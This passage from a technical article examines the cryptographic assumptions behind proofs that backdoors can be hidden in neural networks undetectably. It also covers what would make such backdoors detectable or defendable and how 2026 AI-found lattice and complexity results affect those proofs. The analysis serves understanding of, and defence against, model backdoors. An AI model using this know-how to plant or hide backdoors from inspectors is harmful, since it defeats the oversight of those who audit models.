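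| ReLU network; noise added to trained weights | Sparse PCA, with planted clique as the evidence | The key still works, but inspectors may find it |
| Obfuscated networks | Seeing through iO; inverting a one-way function | Without iO, inspectors may notice the backdoor but still can't make a trigger |
| Compressing first layer | Nothing for hiding; worst-case lattice problems for exclusive use | The backdoor stays hidden, but outsiders may find collisions too |
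| No fast runtime defence for circuits | Seeing through iO; inverting a one-way function | A fast defence may exist |
| Defence by voting or by fast learning | Nothing | Not applicable |

The hardness assumptions for one-way functions, CLWE, sparse PCA and planted clique all concern random instances, and only the one for CLWE has a proof linking it to worst-case hardness. The assumption that iO exists instead covers every pair of equivalent circuits.

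### Which assumptions imply which

Leaving aside iO, the weakest of these assumptions is that one-way functions exist. If LWE is hard, the function that maps $A$, $s$ and $e$ to $(A, As+e)$ is one-way. Planting a clique in a random graph is also a one-way function if finding the clique is hard. The signature backdoor therefore works if either problem is hard. Ding and colleagues note that any one-way function also yields a pseudorandom function, which is enough to make general circuits hard to learn.

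Nobody knows how to derive the hardness of LWE, or even public-key encryption, from one-way functions alone. Russell Impagliazzo gave the name "Minicrypt" to a possible world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, unless it undermines every hard problem or we live in Minicrypt. Public-key encryption can be built from LWE if LWE is hard, or from iO combined with a one-way function, so in Minicrypt LWE would be easy and iO would not exist. The signature backdoor would still work there, but the proofs for random Fourier features and obfuscated networks would not hold.

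LWE is hard if certain approximate lattice problems are hard in the worst case. One of them, GapSVP, is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest vector is below one length or above another. In the version Ding and colleagues use, the second length is slightly more than $n$ times the first. Researchers have good reason to think that GapSVP is not NP-hard when the gap is this large, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

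Planted clique is a separate assumption with a weaker guarantee. In a random graph with $n$ nodes, where each pair is joined with probability one half, the largest clique usually has about $2\log_2 n$ nodes. Spectral methods quickly find a planted clique of more than about $\sqrt{n}$ nodes, but it is conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm finds much smaller ones. A slower search can find them by trying every set of slightly more than $2\log_2 n$ nodes. This works because a clique that large almost certainly comes from the planted one.

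This search takes about $n^{2\log_2 n}$ steps. That running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$. The planted clique argument can't prove that a backdoor stays hidden from a detector that runs longer than this. A random graph with 1,000 nodes contains about 280 billion cliques of all sizes, few enough for a computer to list. The argument therefore guarantees little security for networks of comparable size, although sparse PCA may be harder than the argument shows.

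### Building an obfuscator from standard assumptions

For years, proposed obfuscators relied on new assumptions, and other researchers often broke them. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one from four assumptions that cryptographers already used for other purposes. Bogdanov and colleagues cite this work as grounds for believing that iO exists. The assumptions are:

- LWE is hard.
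- Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard over a large prime field. This problem resembles LWE, but most of the equations are exact and a small random fraction are completely wrong.
- There is a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits.
- In certain pairs of elliptic-curve groups, nobody can efficiently tell a hidden product $ab$ from a random number when given only $a$ and $b$ in hidden form. This must hold even though a "bilinear map" lets anyone multiply a number hidden in one group by a number hidden in the other.

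The bilinear map allows one multiplication, so it can evaluate quadratic formulas on hidden numbers but nothing of higher degree. The obfuscator needs pseudorandom bits computed from a hidden seed $\sigma$, and the formulas for the local generator have higher degree. To get round this, Jain, Lin and Sahai publish

$$b = As + e + \sigma,$$

where $s$ is a much shorter secret and most entries of $e$ are zero. Replacing $\sigma$ with $b - As$ turns each output into a polynomial in $s$. Because $s$ is short, they can compute products of its entries in advance and hide those too, after which a quadratic formula is enough. A small hidden correction repairs the outputs that the non-zero entries of $e$ spoil. This yields a form of encryption whose keys reveal one function of the hidden data and nothing else, and earlier work had shown how to turn such encryption into an obfuscator.

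A second construction by the same team, published in 2022, doesn't need LWE, so a break of LWE would not remove the case for iO. A large quantum computer would remove it, because Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms in elliptic-curve groups and so breaks the fourth assumption. The construction therefore supports the iO-based theorems only when inspectors and defenders have ordinary computers. Lattice-style obfuscators that might withstand quantum attack have been proposed, but they rely on newer and less tested assumptions.

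ARC suggests that a private puncturable function might replace iO in the attack on circuits. Cryptographers can build such functions from LWE, so if ARC is right, the theorem could be proved without elliptic curves.

### Why the circuit theorem needs some hardness

P = NP would mean that every question whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to answer. Most researchers believe it is false, but nobody has proved this. If it were true, polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable. Take all circuits whose descriptions fit in $B$ bits, where $B$ is some fixed polynomial in $n$. A learner could do the following:

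1. Draw $m$ random inputs, labelled by the unknown circuit.
2. Ask whether any circuit with a $B$-bit description that starts with 0 matches all $m$ labels. If not, the first bit must be 1.
3. Fix the remaining bits one at a time in the same way.

Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on the $m$ examples, so if P = NP, each of these questions has a fast answer. After $B$ questions, the learner has a circuit that fits the sample.

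That circuit is probably accurate on new inputs too. A circuit with an error rate above $\eta$ matches $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\eta)^m \le e^{-\eta m}$. There are at most $2^B$ circuits, so the chance that any inaccurate one matches is at most $2^B e^{-\eta m}$. This is below $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

For 10,000-bit circuits, an error rate of 0.1% and a failure probability of 1%, the learner needs about 6.9 million examples.

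Christiano and colleagues proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. If P = NP, polynomial-size circuits can be learned efficiently, so they can be defended efficiently too. The theorem that these circuits can't be defended efficiently therefore needs a hardness assumption, unless its proof also shows that P ≠ NP.

If P = NP, the backdoor in random Fourier features would also be efficiently detectable. Detecting it means deciding whether the weight vectors lie in layers along some direction, and anyone with the key can quickly verify a "yes" answer.

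### Why obfuscation alone is not enough

If P = NP, iO exists for a trivial reason. The obfuscator can order circuit descriptions by size, then alphabetically, and replace each circuit with the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits then have the same obfuscated form, so nobody can tell which one was obfuscated.

If P = NP, the obfuscator can quickly search for an input on which two circuits differ. The circuits are equivalent if there is no such input, so equivalence is also quick to check. The obfuscator can therefore find that first equivalent circuit quickly, one bit at a time, as the learner did.

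If P = NP, iO exists and circuits are still efficiently defendable, so iO alone can't rule out a fast defence. The attack by Christiano and colleagues would fail at the step that swaps the correct answer on the trigger for a wrong one, because that step needs a pseudorandom function and none would exist.

### If only one-way functions fail

One-way functions might not exist even if P ≠ NP, because NP problems could be hard in the worst case but easy on random instances. In that event, no white-box backdoor could give its owner exclusive power. The procedure that plants a backdoor is itself a function that turns random numbers into a model. Anyone able to invert it could start from the finished model and recover random numbers that would have produced it, along with a working key. (Strictly, the failure of one-way functions guarantees such an inverter only for infinitely many sizes of the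 problem, not for all of them.)

The recovered key would also prove tampering for random Fourier features, but not for a compressing first layer, because honest compressing layers have keys too.

The effect on runtime defence depends on whether iO exists. Let $Z$ be a circuit that always outputs 0, and suppose someone can invert the function that maps the obfuscator's random numbers to an obfuscated copy of $Z$. They could then test whether another circuit $C$ of the same size ever outputs 1 by obfuscating $C$ and looking for random numbers with which the obfuscator turns $Z$ into the same result.

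If $C$ never outputs 1, it is equivalent to $Z$, so obfuscated copies of the two are hard to tell apart and the search succeeds about as often as it would for $Z$. If $C$ outputs 1 on some input, so does its obfuscated copy, and no choice of random numbers can make the obfuscator turn $Z$ into that copy. The search therefore solves an NP-complete problem, deciding whether $C$ ever outputs 1. So if iO exists but one-way functions don't, fast randomised algorithms solve every NP problem, at least for infinitely many input sizes. Given iO, the circuit theorem needs little more than the worst-case hardness of NP.

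If neither iO nor one-way functions exist, the known attack on circuits fails, but circuits may still not be defendable. The learner in the P = NP argument must find a matching circuit for any sample the attacker's choices produce. An algorithm that inverts functions on random inputs may fail on some of these samples.

### New attacks on lattice problems

The most important recent attack exploits structure that the backdoor theorems don't use. A structured lattice has an algebraic symmetry, so a short list of numbers generates a block of the matrix $A$, which makes keys smaller and encryption faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that practical attacks had not used this symmetry and had treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones.

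On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an unreleased version of its model Claude, that exploits the symmetry. It solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured relatives of LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, had studied the results in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring polynomial factors, as

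$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block and $k$ is the number of blocks. For fixed $k$ this is quasi-polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that nobody can still regard these structured problems as hard for quantum computers, whereas generic LWE was apparently still standing.

The attack is far from practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US structured-lattice standards for encryption and signatures, keep $n$ at 256 and raise $k$ for more security. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. One implemented backdoor, by Ngo and colleagues, uses Dilithium2 signatures, which belong to this family because ML-DSA grew out of Dilithium.

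The backdoor in random Fourier features depends on ordinary LWE, whose matrix has no such symmetry. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, whether structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic tried, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they put in.

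Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the foundations of unstructured lattice cryptography. According to the titles listed in *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), one shows that an LWE solver could be used with a quantum computer to find approximately shortest vectors. This adds another worst-case problem to the evidence that LWE is hard. A second gives a public-key encryption scheme based on GapSVP, with no quantum step in the proof.

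Ordinary LWE has also lost a little ground. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proves that a classical algorithm can detect LWE samples in time

$$2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}.$$

The algorithm works for polynomially growing moduli with very small errors, or for faster-growing moduli with polynomially large errors. At $n = 1{,}000$, $\ln\ln n$ is about 1.9, so, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 520. The backdoor theorems need only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and an algorithm with an exponent this large is far from polynomial time.

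None of the backdoor theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether certain logical formulas have a solution takes time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not establish P = NP. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm used in the refutation is plain exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

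The theorem behind the refutation does lead to new attacks. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation ChatGPT wrote when prompted by a cryptographer, applies the theorem to structured LWE with secrets made of 0s and 1s. The exponent drops by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ measures the size of the encoded problem, but only at astronomical sizes.

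The refutation is also relevant to iO, because recovering the seed of a local generator amounts to solving a formula of the kind OpenAI's algorithm handles. Jain, Lin and Sahai need the generator to withstand attacks taking time $2^{n^{\delta}}$ for some constant $\delta > 0$. An attack with an exponent only slightly smaller than $n$, such as $n/\sqrt{\log n}$, doesn't violate this requirement, because that exponent eventually exceeds $n^{0.99}$.

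A scheme can fail while the problem behind it stays hard. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published constructions, several based on lattices. Every failure was in what the designers had built on top of the hardness assumption. One commitment scheme, which is supposed to fix a message in advance, let its user reveal any message afterwards. A backdoor could fail in the same way, for example through a weakness in its hash function.

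### The December 2026 announcement

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) had written that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to, but that expectation no longer held by the end of the year.

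The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

This is indirect support for the lattice assumptions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, so a fast, practical method for solving the relevant problems on every lattice would threaten them too. A polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary LWE would give such a method, at least in theory and with a quantum computer. If the standards are unaffected, the new weaknesses evidently don't provide one. But the announcement covers only these findings, not the hardness of lattice problems in general. The standards also have fixed sizes, whereas the theorems concern how difficulty grows as the problems get larger.

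The signature backdoor is the easiest to repair, because Snoogle could switch to another signature scheme if the one it used turned out to be weak. Ngo and colleagues used Ed25519, which relies on elliptic curves, and van Harskamp used RSA. Neither is among the post-quantum standards, so the statement does not cover them.

The obfuscator of Jain, Lin and Sahai has less room for substitution because its bilinear map comes from elliptic curves. Smart's derivation takes its main theorem partly from a preprint on discrete logarithms in elliptic-curve groups, so researchers are already applying the new techniques to those groups. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings affect the groups this obfuscator needs until the companies name the algorithms.
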